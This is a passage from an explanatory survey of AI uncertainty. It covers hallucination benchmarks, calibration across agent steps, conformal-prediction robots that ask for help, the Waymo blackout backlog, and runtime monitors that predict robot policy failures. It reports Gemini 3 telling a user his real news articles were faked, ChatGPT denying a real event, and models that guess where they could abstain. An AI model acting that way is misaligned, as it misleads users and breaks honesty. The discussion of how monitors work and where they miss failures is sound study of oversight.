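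The testing company Artificial Analysis combines both requirements in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a target of 0.5. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

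| | About April 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 17% (Grok 4.20) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon) |

The April figures come from an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' test, so the comparison is rough. In both columns, the most accurate model does not have the lowest hallucination rate. A very small model can also have a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, once had the lowest rate, at 1%.

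A model can be highly accurate and still guess often when it does not know the answer. On a board that Artificial Analysis published before Fable 5.2 came out, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 43. It therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%, which means it guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly.

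### Events after the training data end

Every model's training data stop at a cutoff date, and some models have denied real events that happened later. In November 2025 Karpathy described how Google's Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, it responded that he had faked them. He had forgotten to switch on its search tool, and the model accepted the date once the tool was on. In January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told a Wired journalist that the capture had not happened. Claude and Gemini searched the web and gave correct accounts.

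Such a denial would be reasonable if the event were supposed to have happened before the cutoff. Suppose a given president has a one in 1,000 chance of being captured in a given year, and the training text would have a 99.99% chance of mentioning the capture. If the text doesn't mention it, the chance that it happened falls to about one in ten million. If the year is after the cutoff, the lack of a mention is not evidence, so the chance stays at one in 1,000, and a user's report should raise it. Likewise, an object's absence from a catalogue is informative only if the catalogue would have listed it.

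A model that doesn't have the current date cannot tell which of these cases applies. Developers can state the date in the model's instructions so that it can work out that its information may be months or years old. The model still won't know what has happened since, and the date helps only if the model accepts it, which Gemini 3 at first did not.

Familiar names may make outdated answers more likely. If someone asks who leads a well-known company, the company's name activates the model's known-name features even if the leader has changed since the training cutoff. AbstentionBench includes questions whose correct answers changed after the models' training. Models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on the questions whose answers had changed.

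Search can supply facts that a model lacks, but the model still has to decide whether the results answer the question. Search results can be out of date or contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

### Uncertainty across an agent's steps

A wrong answer in a chat is often the end of the matter, but an agent may act on it. Language-model agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as search engines, and each step builds on the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers by where the uncertainty comes from, how researchers estimate it and at which stage of the agent's work it arises. They distinguish five sources, which call for different responses:

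| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | "Book my usual flight", when the user has two | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | A price that changed after the cutoff | Look it up or hand over |
| Tools and surroundings | Two search results that disagree | Check another source |
| Earlier steps | A misread date that every later step uses | Go back and plan again |
| Other agents | Three agents that agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

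An agent cannot choose a response from a single confidence number alone. Confidence numbers from separate steps are also hard to combine, because the steps may depend on each other. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly states 50% confidence in each. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if a single coin toss decides both steps, and heads makes both succeed, the true chance is 50%. If heads makes only the first succeed and tails only the second, the chance is zero. The product is wrong in both cases, even though the agent is calibrated at each step. Dependence between steps also undermines the usual guarantees of conformal prediction, which some robot planners use to decide when to ask for help.

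Overconfidence grows when an agent multiplies its confidence in each step to estimate the chance that all the steps succeed. If it states 90% confidence in each of four independent steps that each succeed 75% of the time, its estimate is 66%, while the true chance is 32%. In a test with chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found average calibration errors of 16 to 20 percentage points per step and 36 to 53 points for the whole chain.

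They also measured how an agent's forecast of its final success changes during a task. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, answered 300 questions that required it to search for and combine facts in at most six steps. It was right 66% of the time. Its forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. These errors partly cancel when all steps are pooled, so the pooled calibration error is only 12.5 points. Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 72% of the time, but it was overconfident at every step, and its pooled error was 25 points.

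Longer tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to do something like put an object in its place. A planning program computed how many steps the task still needed, and the researchers counted a step as an error if it increased that number.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Forecast minus actual success, first ten steps | −12 points | +30 points |
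| Forecast minus actual success, last ten steps | +42 points | +83 points |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average stated confidence in that step | 86% | 84% |
| Runs that made up the lost ground after the first error | 60% | 63% |
| Runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

Both agents usually made their first error early and with high confidence. A rule that made them ask for help when their confidence in a step fell below 75% would probably have missed most of these errors.

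Lin and colleagues think agents fail after recovering from an error because they have used too many steps, which is probably part of the explanation. By their figures, about 78% of the Qwen agent's runs without an error succeeded, compared with 10% of runs with one. But hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures, so the gap overstates the damage an error does.

The number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agents' own forecasts, because successful runs tend to finish early. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the forecasts. Llama's forecasts tended to be higher when it was going to fail. But on the shorter search tasks, Gemini's forecasts predicted success better than the step count did, so developers need to test an agent's stated confidence on the tasks they want it to do.

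Even with a well-calibrated forecast, an agent must also consider how harmful a mistake would be when deciding whether to stop and ask. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose each mistake has a 20% chance of happening, and the agent loses 0.5 points for opening the wrong file, 50 for misdirecting the email, and 1 for interrupting the user. Asking would prevent an expected loss of 0.1 points for the file and 10 for the email, so the agent should ask only about the email.

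Little public data exists on how often agents in everyday use ask questions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent helps decide when a person should step in. The comparison doesn't establish that the questions came before the mistakes, and in the household tests, most mistakes were steps that the agents were confident about.

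## Robots that ask for help, from 2023

An overconfident agent with a fixed confidence threshold asks for help too rarely. Engineers can instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from examples with known answers. It turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Unlike the algorithms that learn when to ask a mentor, it doesn't need exact distances between situations, so engineers can add it to existing language models.

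### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Their system, KnowNo, gives a language model the instruction and a written description of the scene. The model proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The program then presents these to the model as a multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model gives each letter as its confidence in that action. KnowNo compares letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

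To calibrate the system, engineers collect situations in which they know the right action. For each one they compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. With N situations and an acceptable error rate ε, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If that score is q, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one action remains and otherwise asks for help.

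Suppose the kitchen robot's makers have 19 calibration situations and accept an error rate of 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.30.

| Instruction and scene | Confidence in the leading actions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave", one plastic bowl | plastic bowl 0.91 | acts |
| The same, with a plastic and a metal bowl | plastic bowl 0.48, metal bowl 0.36 | asks which bowl |
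| "Load the dishwasher", a nebuliser among the plates | load everything 0.85, leave the nebuliser 0.08 | acts, wrongly |

The guarantee assumes that the 19 calibration situations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The score of the right action in the new situation is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The robot keeps that action if its score is among the lowest 18, so the probability of keeping it is 18/20, or 90%. A lower error rate needs more examples. At 1%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 calibration scores, so the robot would have to keep every action and always ask for help.

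The set contains the right action with a probability of at least 1 − ε, averaged over random calibration sets and new situations. The probability for a single calibration set can be lower. With 19 examples, it falls below 80% for about 8% of calibration sets. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each task by the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

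This method works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but with a poor model the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often. The guarantee covers the set of actions the robot keeps. It extends to completed tasks only if the person always answers correctly, the description mentions every relevant object, and the robot can carry out the action it chooses. If the camera software reports the nebuliser as a kettle, the language model doesn't receive the information it needs.

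### Experiments with real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One, an arm, sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the instructions only partly revealed. The other worked in an office kitchen, putting objects in drawers, bins or a microwave. The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds actions in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods would produce equally good plans.

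| | Right plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food: KnowNo, target 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food: Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food: no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen: KnowNo, target 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen: no help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92% of trials in the food experiment. In the kitchen, the robot completed 11 percentage points fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee does not cover those failures.

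These experiments used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, so the help rates are a poor guide to current models. Help rates also depended on the model used. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, so KnowNo asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks with that model.

### Averages and unfamiliar situations

A robot can meet the guarantee while failing whenever something unforeseen appears. Suppose 5% of situations involve objects its makers never thought of. If the robot fails in all of these and succeeds in 95% of the others, its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%. If it moves to a home where 30% of situations involve such objects, its success rate falls to 66.5%. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new situations are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

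Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, mention two ways to correct for shifted data, including weighted conformal prediction. This method gives a calibration example more weight if similar situations are more common after deployment than in the calibration data. It requires the ratio between the two frequencies, which engineers often don't know. Suppose only four of 400 calibration examples involve a pet, but 20% of situations in the new home do. Those four examples then carry a fifth of the total weight, so the threshold may depend heavily on them. If no calibration example involves a pet, weighting can't correct for the pet's presence.

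The other repair calculates how far the success rate could fall. This corrects the guarantee but doesn't make the robot any safer. If 20% of situations are new and the rest are as before, a guaranteed success rate of 90% falls to 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Even if the robot never failed in familiar situations, the guarantee would be at most 80%.

Engineers can also recalibrate with examples from the new setting. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 examples of single-step tasks, and four hours for tasks with several steps. This is little work when a robot moves to a new kitchen, but nobody can collect examples of objects they haven't thought of.

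### Fewer and better questions

Later researchers tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) proposes a method in which people first mark the valid actions in a set of example tasks, and a language model writes an explanation of why they are valid. For a new task, the program retrieves the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. The model can then choose the valid actions directly, or give confidences for conformal prediction.

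The tests used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, some of them dangerous, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. The conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the right action | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked when the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
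| Wrong when it didn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Listed exactly the valid actions | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

The direct version asked for help slightly more often than the conformal one, but only when it needed to, so a low help rate is not a good goal in itself. The content of a question also matters, because a robot can ask at the right time but include an irrelevant option, such as offering a Coke, a Sprite and an apple to someone who wants a soda. On these tasks, the direct version did better than the conformal one on every measure in the table except the number of questions. The direct version has no guarantee, but the conformal version's guarantee would not hold on new kinds of task.

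*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model so that the robot needs to ask fewer questions. It recalculates the conformal threshold at intervals during training, and actions that score above the threshold form the prediction set. It penalises the model when the set contains both the right action and the highest-scoring wrong one. The penalty is close to zero when the right action is missing, so the model can first learn to include the right action and then to exclude wrong ones.

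They tested this on a small model, Gemma 3 1B, in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. With a target of 95%, the planner asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It completed 50% of missions without asking any questions, compared with 41%. Both versions produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions. Before any fine-tuning, the planner asked at every step, so ordinary training on the task accounts for most of the reduction in requests. The benefit depended on the target. At 85% the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% it fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

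Wang and colleagues then used the same threshold on 80 missions in a smaller grid with cars, traffic cones and fire hydrants, which had not appeared in training or calibration. The planner still succeeded in 98% of missions and asked for help at 6% of steps. Conformal prediction can therefore still work under some distribution shifts, but this one was mild because the missions were of the same four types and the planner received the name and position of every object.

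### Acting, asking or learning

Asking users what they want doesn't help if the robot can't do it. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that distinguishes between uncertainty about what the user wants and the robot's inability to do it. The program that controls the robot's arm proposes ten sequences of movements. A second model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results. The system merges identical descriptions, adds "none of the above" as an option and uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep.

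| Options kept | Response |
|---|---|
| One sequence of movements | Carry it out |
| More than one option | Ask the user a question |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask a person to guide the arm, then learn from the correction |

The vision-language model tended to be overconfident when all ten proposals were alike. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every proposal puts it in the right-hand hole. The model may accept this without considering that the user could be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model first list the user's possible intentions and their probabilities, then judge the proposals under each intention. In this example, the model now gives "none of the above" some probability because the user could be left-handed.

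They compared the system with two others. In one, a person watched the robot and intervened at will. In the other, the robot asked for intervention when several copies of its control program disagreed. The figures show the average share of time steps that needed a person:

| Task | Act, ask or learn | Person decides | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
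| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement is a poor trigger for asking for help because there are many good ways to grasp a cup. The researchers counted each question to the user as a single time step, which probably understates the effort of answering it. The tests were also small, with 40 trials per task. Learning from a correction changes the robot's movements, so engineers then have to recalibrate the system.

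### Asking along a route

A robot that follows directions through a building makes many decisions, and a wrong turn changes what it sees next. Feliren and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction, which treats every step as a separate example, missed its targets for such robots. With a target of 90%, one navigation model's sets of possible moves contained the right move at only 85% of steps in buildings it had not been trained on.

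Their method, episode-normalised conformal prediction (ENCP), first adjusts the score of each move:

adjusted score = nonconformity score / (2 − highest confidence at that step)

The method divides scores by 1.1 if the model's confidence in its top-ranked move is 0.9, and by 1.6 if it is 0.4. The larger divisor makes it easier for other moves to stay in the set. The method then keeps only the largest adjusted score for a right move from each calibration route. If routes are exchangeable, the sets contain the right move at every step of a new route with at least the chosen probability, regardless of the route's length or how much its steps depend on each other. KnowNo also calibrates whole plans, but it assumes a fixed number of steps.

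When calibration and test routes came from the same group of buildings, the share of fully covered routes was, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In unseen buildings, it fell below the target for five of the six combinations of navigation model and dataset. The share of individual steps covered met its targets in unseen buildings, but the sets of moves were much larger. For the model above, coverage rose to 96.5% of steps while the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

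With sets this large, a robot that asked whenever more than one move remained would ask constantly. Feliren and colleagues simulated robots that asked only when the set exceeded a certain size:

| Ask when the set has more than | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never ask) | 0% | 71.2% |
| 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The simulated helper knew the goal and the whole map and never made a mistake, so human helpers would probably achieve less.

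A robot can also respond to uncertainty by being more careful instead of asking for help. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, used conformal prediction to decide how far a simulated robot should stay from obstacles. The robot succeeded 91.5% of the time with a margin that adapted to the surroundings, compared with 87.8% with a fixed margin, and the adaptive margin lengthened its path less.

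### The San Francisco blackout

In most of these experiments, a helper was free whenever a robot asked, but driverless cars in a fleet have to share their helpers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Cars waited at intersections for answers, and Waymo suspended its service in the evening.

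Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused in January to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo's data came out at a city hearing on 2 March and showed 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so they stopped about twice each on average. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which seems to be a misreading.

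The same summary lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, contrasted these waits with the 30 seconds that state law requires.

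### Why simultaneous requests overwhelm staff

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a fleet of 600 cars shares 15 remote staff, who each take one minute to answer a request. Each car drives for an hour between requests on an ordinary evening, but only ten minutes in a blackout.

| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | 10 | 55 |
| Requests that staff can answer per minute | 15 | 15 |
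| Average wait before an answer begins | about 1 second | about 29 minutes |
| Cars standing still | about 10 | about 450 |

On the ordinary evening, requests arrive independently, and enough staff are usually free to handle small clusters of them. In the blackout, staff can answer only 15 requests per minute, so answering each of the 600 cars once takes 40 minutes. Each car spends ten of those minutes driving and 30 standing still. Demand rises about fivefold, but the wait grows from a second to half an hour. Avoiding a lasting queue would take about 55 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days.

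The important assumption is that one event makes many cars ask for help at once. Each request can be sensible on its own, and a test of a single car would not reveal the problem. Waymo's real staffing is also thin for such an event. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request took one minute, they could answer at most one per car every 43 minutes.

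Managing the queue poorly can make the delays worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Staff may then need to free certain cars first, but a system that treats each car separately can't work out the order.

### Criticism and changes

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake.

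An earthquake might also cut off the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to ask anyone for help. Several companies say their cars usually pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. Smith argues that a car has not reached a proper minimal risk condition if it merely pauses in a lane of traffic in a way a human driver would not. Waymo's recalls mostly concern the opposite error, driving on when the car should have stopped.

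Faster answers help only if they are correct. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo's cars can reject advice, but this one followed it. KnowNo's guarantee also depends on people answering correctly. If a robot asks for help in 60% of tasks and people answer 5% of its questions incorrectly, its success rate can fall by three percentage points.

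The same report found that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests the staff could handle. Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo admitted at the hearing that it had performed badly. It has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer checks with a person. It had introduced those checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritising problems. Fewer checks should prevent a repeat of this backlog, but a car may proceed when a person would have told it to wait. The change would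 help less in a disaster where cars had to judge something else, such as whether a damaged bridge is safe to cross. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

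## Monitors for learned robot policies, from 2023

A robot that stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar needs too much help, and it can still make mistakes with familiar things. Researchers have therefore built runtime monitors, separate programs that watch a robot while it works, to predict when its policy (the program that chooses its actions) will fail.

### From novelty to failure

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, because the colour has nothing to do with the task, but neural networks are often very uncertain in such cases.

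The importance of an error also depends on the situation. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone that fails to detect unfamiliar objects. Missing a distant bird is unlikely to cause a collision, but missing a nearby tree could. A single missed detection may be tolerable, but if the drone was trained on daytime images, it may miss obstacles in image after image at night. Sinha and colleagues argue that a monitor should assess how errors affect the whole robot instead of one component.

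Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to reject wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after they brightened the images by a factor of two. Suppose a perfect novelty detector receives 1,000 of each:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
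|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images (accepted) | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened images (flagged) | 804 | 196 |

The detector catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, and 804 of its 1,000 alarms are unnecessary.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, every alarm was justified, because a network cannot correctly label a class it was not trained to recognise. But in most of these tests the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. The ranking of six real monitors also changed when the researchers graded them on detecting errors instead of novelty. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also grades monitors on detecting errors, and notes that a network usually gets some of its own training images wrong.

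A monitor can learn the signs of failure only from situations that somebody has sampled. Suppose the kitchen robot's makers have recorded 10,000 attempts to pick up mugs and plates. Those records don't show whether the robot's grip would crush a nebuliser, so a monitor built from them alone can't predict that. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety guarantees virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components. Novelty detection is still useful because it can indicate that a prediction of success has little evidence behind it, although it doesn't show that the robot will fail.

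### Familiar parts in a misleading whole

Some failures involve only familiar objects. Passengers in Tesla cars have reported that the driving software disengaged behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and that cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The software recognised the lights and signs correctly but failed to account for their surroundings. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies and distinguishes them from semantic shift.

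Elhafsi and colleagues recreated these cases in a driving simulator, where the car stopped in dangerous places such as the middle of an intersection. Twice a second, their monitor turned the camera image into a written list of objects and their locations, such as "traffic light on a truck". A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then assessed whether anything on the list might cause the car to make a mistake. The researchers compared this monitor with the Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty of the object detection software. In a separate test, the monitors had to detect that software's errors.

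| | Semantic anomalies detected | False alarms | Software errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

A car would need both kinds of monitor, because the language model found misleading scenes but almost none of the software's errors, while SCOD did the reverse.

The 92% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because one alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection, while the researchers counted false alarms separately for every observation. If an anomaly stays in view for five observations, a monitor that raises alarms at random on 22% of observations will score a detection 71% of the time. A second run, which gave the language model accurate descriptions of each scene, is better evidence. The model detected every anomaly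 and raised false alarms on only 8% of ordinary observations. Most of its mistakes in the first run therefore came from the descriptions, which sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With those descriptions, it raised nearly one false alarm per second in ordinary traffic-light scenes.

A monitor can judge a scene much as a person would and still be bad at predicting what a learned policy will do. Elhafsi and colleagues tested a language model as the monitor for a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls, sometimes with another object on the table. The monitor flagged 86% of objects chosen to resemble the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and 16% of those that looked different. This largely matched human judgement. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object, often by reaching for empty parts of the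 table, and the monitor had no way to predict these failures. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concludes that such a monitor needs information about what the particular machine can and cannot do.

### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

A language model may take several seconds to answer, and a moving robot can crash in that time. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) address this with AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector, a slow reasoner and a set of fallback plans.

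The fast detector uses a small language model to convert a description of the scene into a vector e. It compares this with the vectors e_i from earlier trips on which the robot worked reliably:

anomaly score = −max_i cos(e, e_i)

The score is high if nothing in the robot's experience resembles the scene. The engineers set the threshold so that 95% of the earlier scenes score below it. Computing the scene's vector takes about 0.03 seconds on a drone's onboard computer. When the stored scenes were varied enough, this detector was more accurate than asking GPT-4 whether a scene was unusual.

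An alarm starts the slow reasoner, a larger language model that decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the drone must stay within reach of its fallbacks. AESOP plans a path to each available fallback, such as a car park or an open field, and makes all the paths identical for the first K time steps, where K is the most steps the model can need to answer. The drone follows this shared part while it waits, which usually means slowing down. If the model decides the anomaly is harmless, the drone continues its delivery.

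In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after it detected the danger succeeded in 15%.

The simulations assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds and planned four seconds ahead. In timing tests for the real drone, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. At the simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second, a drone would fly 47 metres in that time, compared with less than four metres in 1.5 seconds. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds but was less accurate. It triggered a fallback for 82% of dangerous anomalies and 28% of harmless ones, compared with 89% and 10% for GPT-4. Newer models may be faster, but K has to cover the slowest answer, and an answer may never arrive if the connection is lost.

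The 100% figure also measures only whether the drone carried out the decision, not whether the decision was right. If the fast detector catches 95% of dangerous situations and the reasoner acts on 89% of those, the drone takes a fallback in about 85% of all dangerous situations.

Fallbacks can be dangerous too, for example if a drone with limited sensing lands on a busy road. AESOP relies on safe regions that engineers define in advance. Hodge and colleagues describe a later system, FORTRESS, that generates fallbacks during operation and rejects any that are close to a known failure. This gives a robot more options in a new place, but the check can't rule out failures that nobody has recorded.

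### Monitors for policies that output movements

Many newer robots have no separate list of detected objects or written plan for a monitor to check. A single network turns camera images directly into movements, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model does so according to a written instruction. Researchers have tried several signals for predicting when such policies will fail:

| Monitor | Signal | Learns from failures? |
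|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Conflict between successive plans, and lack of progress on video | no |
| FAIL-Detect | Departure from what happens in successful runs | no |
| SAFE | Features inside the VLA model | yes |
| INSIGHT | Uncertainty about each piece of a planned movement | yes |

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents **Sentinel**. The policies studied plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so successive plans overlap. If a robot plans 16 actions and carries out eight, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Large differences between these overlapping parts suggest erratic behaviour.

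Each time the policy plans, Sentinel samples many plans and measures how much their distribution has changed. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would cause false alarms, because a policy may be equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and two random plans would then disagree half the time even if nothing was wrong. Sentinel adds up the changes during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

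Suppose 95% of successful runs finish with a total of at most 20. A run that adds 4 to the total at each planning step triggers an alarm at the sixth step, while one that adds 1.2 triggers it only at the 17th. The total detects mild but persistent jitter, though the warning may come late.

A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch this, Sentinel gives a vision-language model video of the run, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot is usually less urgent than an erratic one, but it would be too long if the robot had put the object somewhere dangerous, such as on a hot stove.

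Sentinel detected over 97% of failures in tests with simulated and real robots that moved around and handled objects. Combining its consistency check and video check caught 18% more failures than using either alone. Agia and colleagues prove that the consistency check raises a false alarm in at most a chosen share δ of successful runs, provided new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. This limit does not cover the video check, so if δ is 5% and the video check wrongly stops another 5% of successful runs, the total false alarm rate could reach 10%. A policy that succeeds in an unusual way may also trigger more false alarms than δ allows. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents the same design and notes that it needs only successful runs and a description of the task.

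**FAIL-Detect**, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also learns only from successful runs, so its developers don't have to collect examples of failure. It reduces the robot's observations and planned actions to a score at each step, and uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for flagging a failure. But a monitor trained only on successes can't easily distinguish a failure from a new way of succeeding, so it remains close to a novelty detector.

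In the same year, Gu and colleagues introduced **SAFE**, which trains a small network on the internal features of a VLA model during successful and failed runs. The network outputs a failure score, and they tested it on tasks left out of its training. This can work if failures produce similar internal features across tasks. The network could still miss a new kind of failure on a new task.

Some VLA models produce movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) computed four measures of uncertainty for each token and trained a small network to decide from their pattern whether the robot needed help. In the main version, a person labelled every step of the training runs according to whether the planned movement contributed to the task.

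They tested it on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as putting corn in a pot. In the new situations, objects were in different places or had not appeared before.

| Test situations | Trained on | Steps needing help that it detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | familiar | 78% | 80% |
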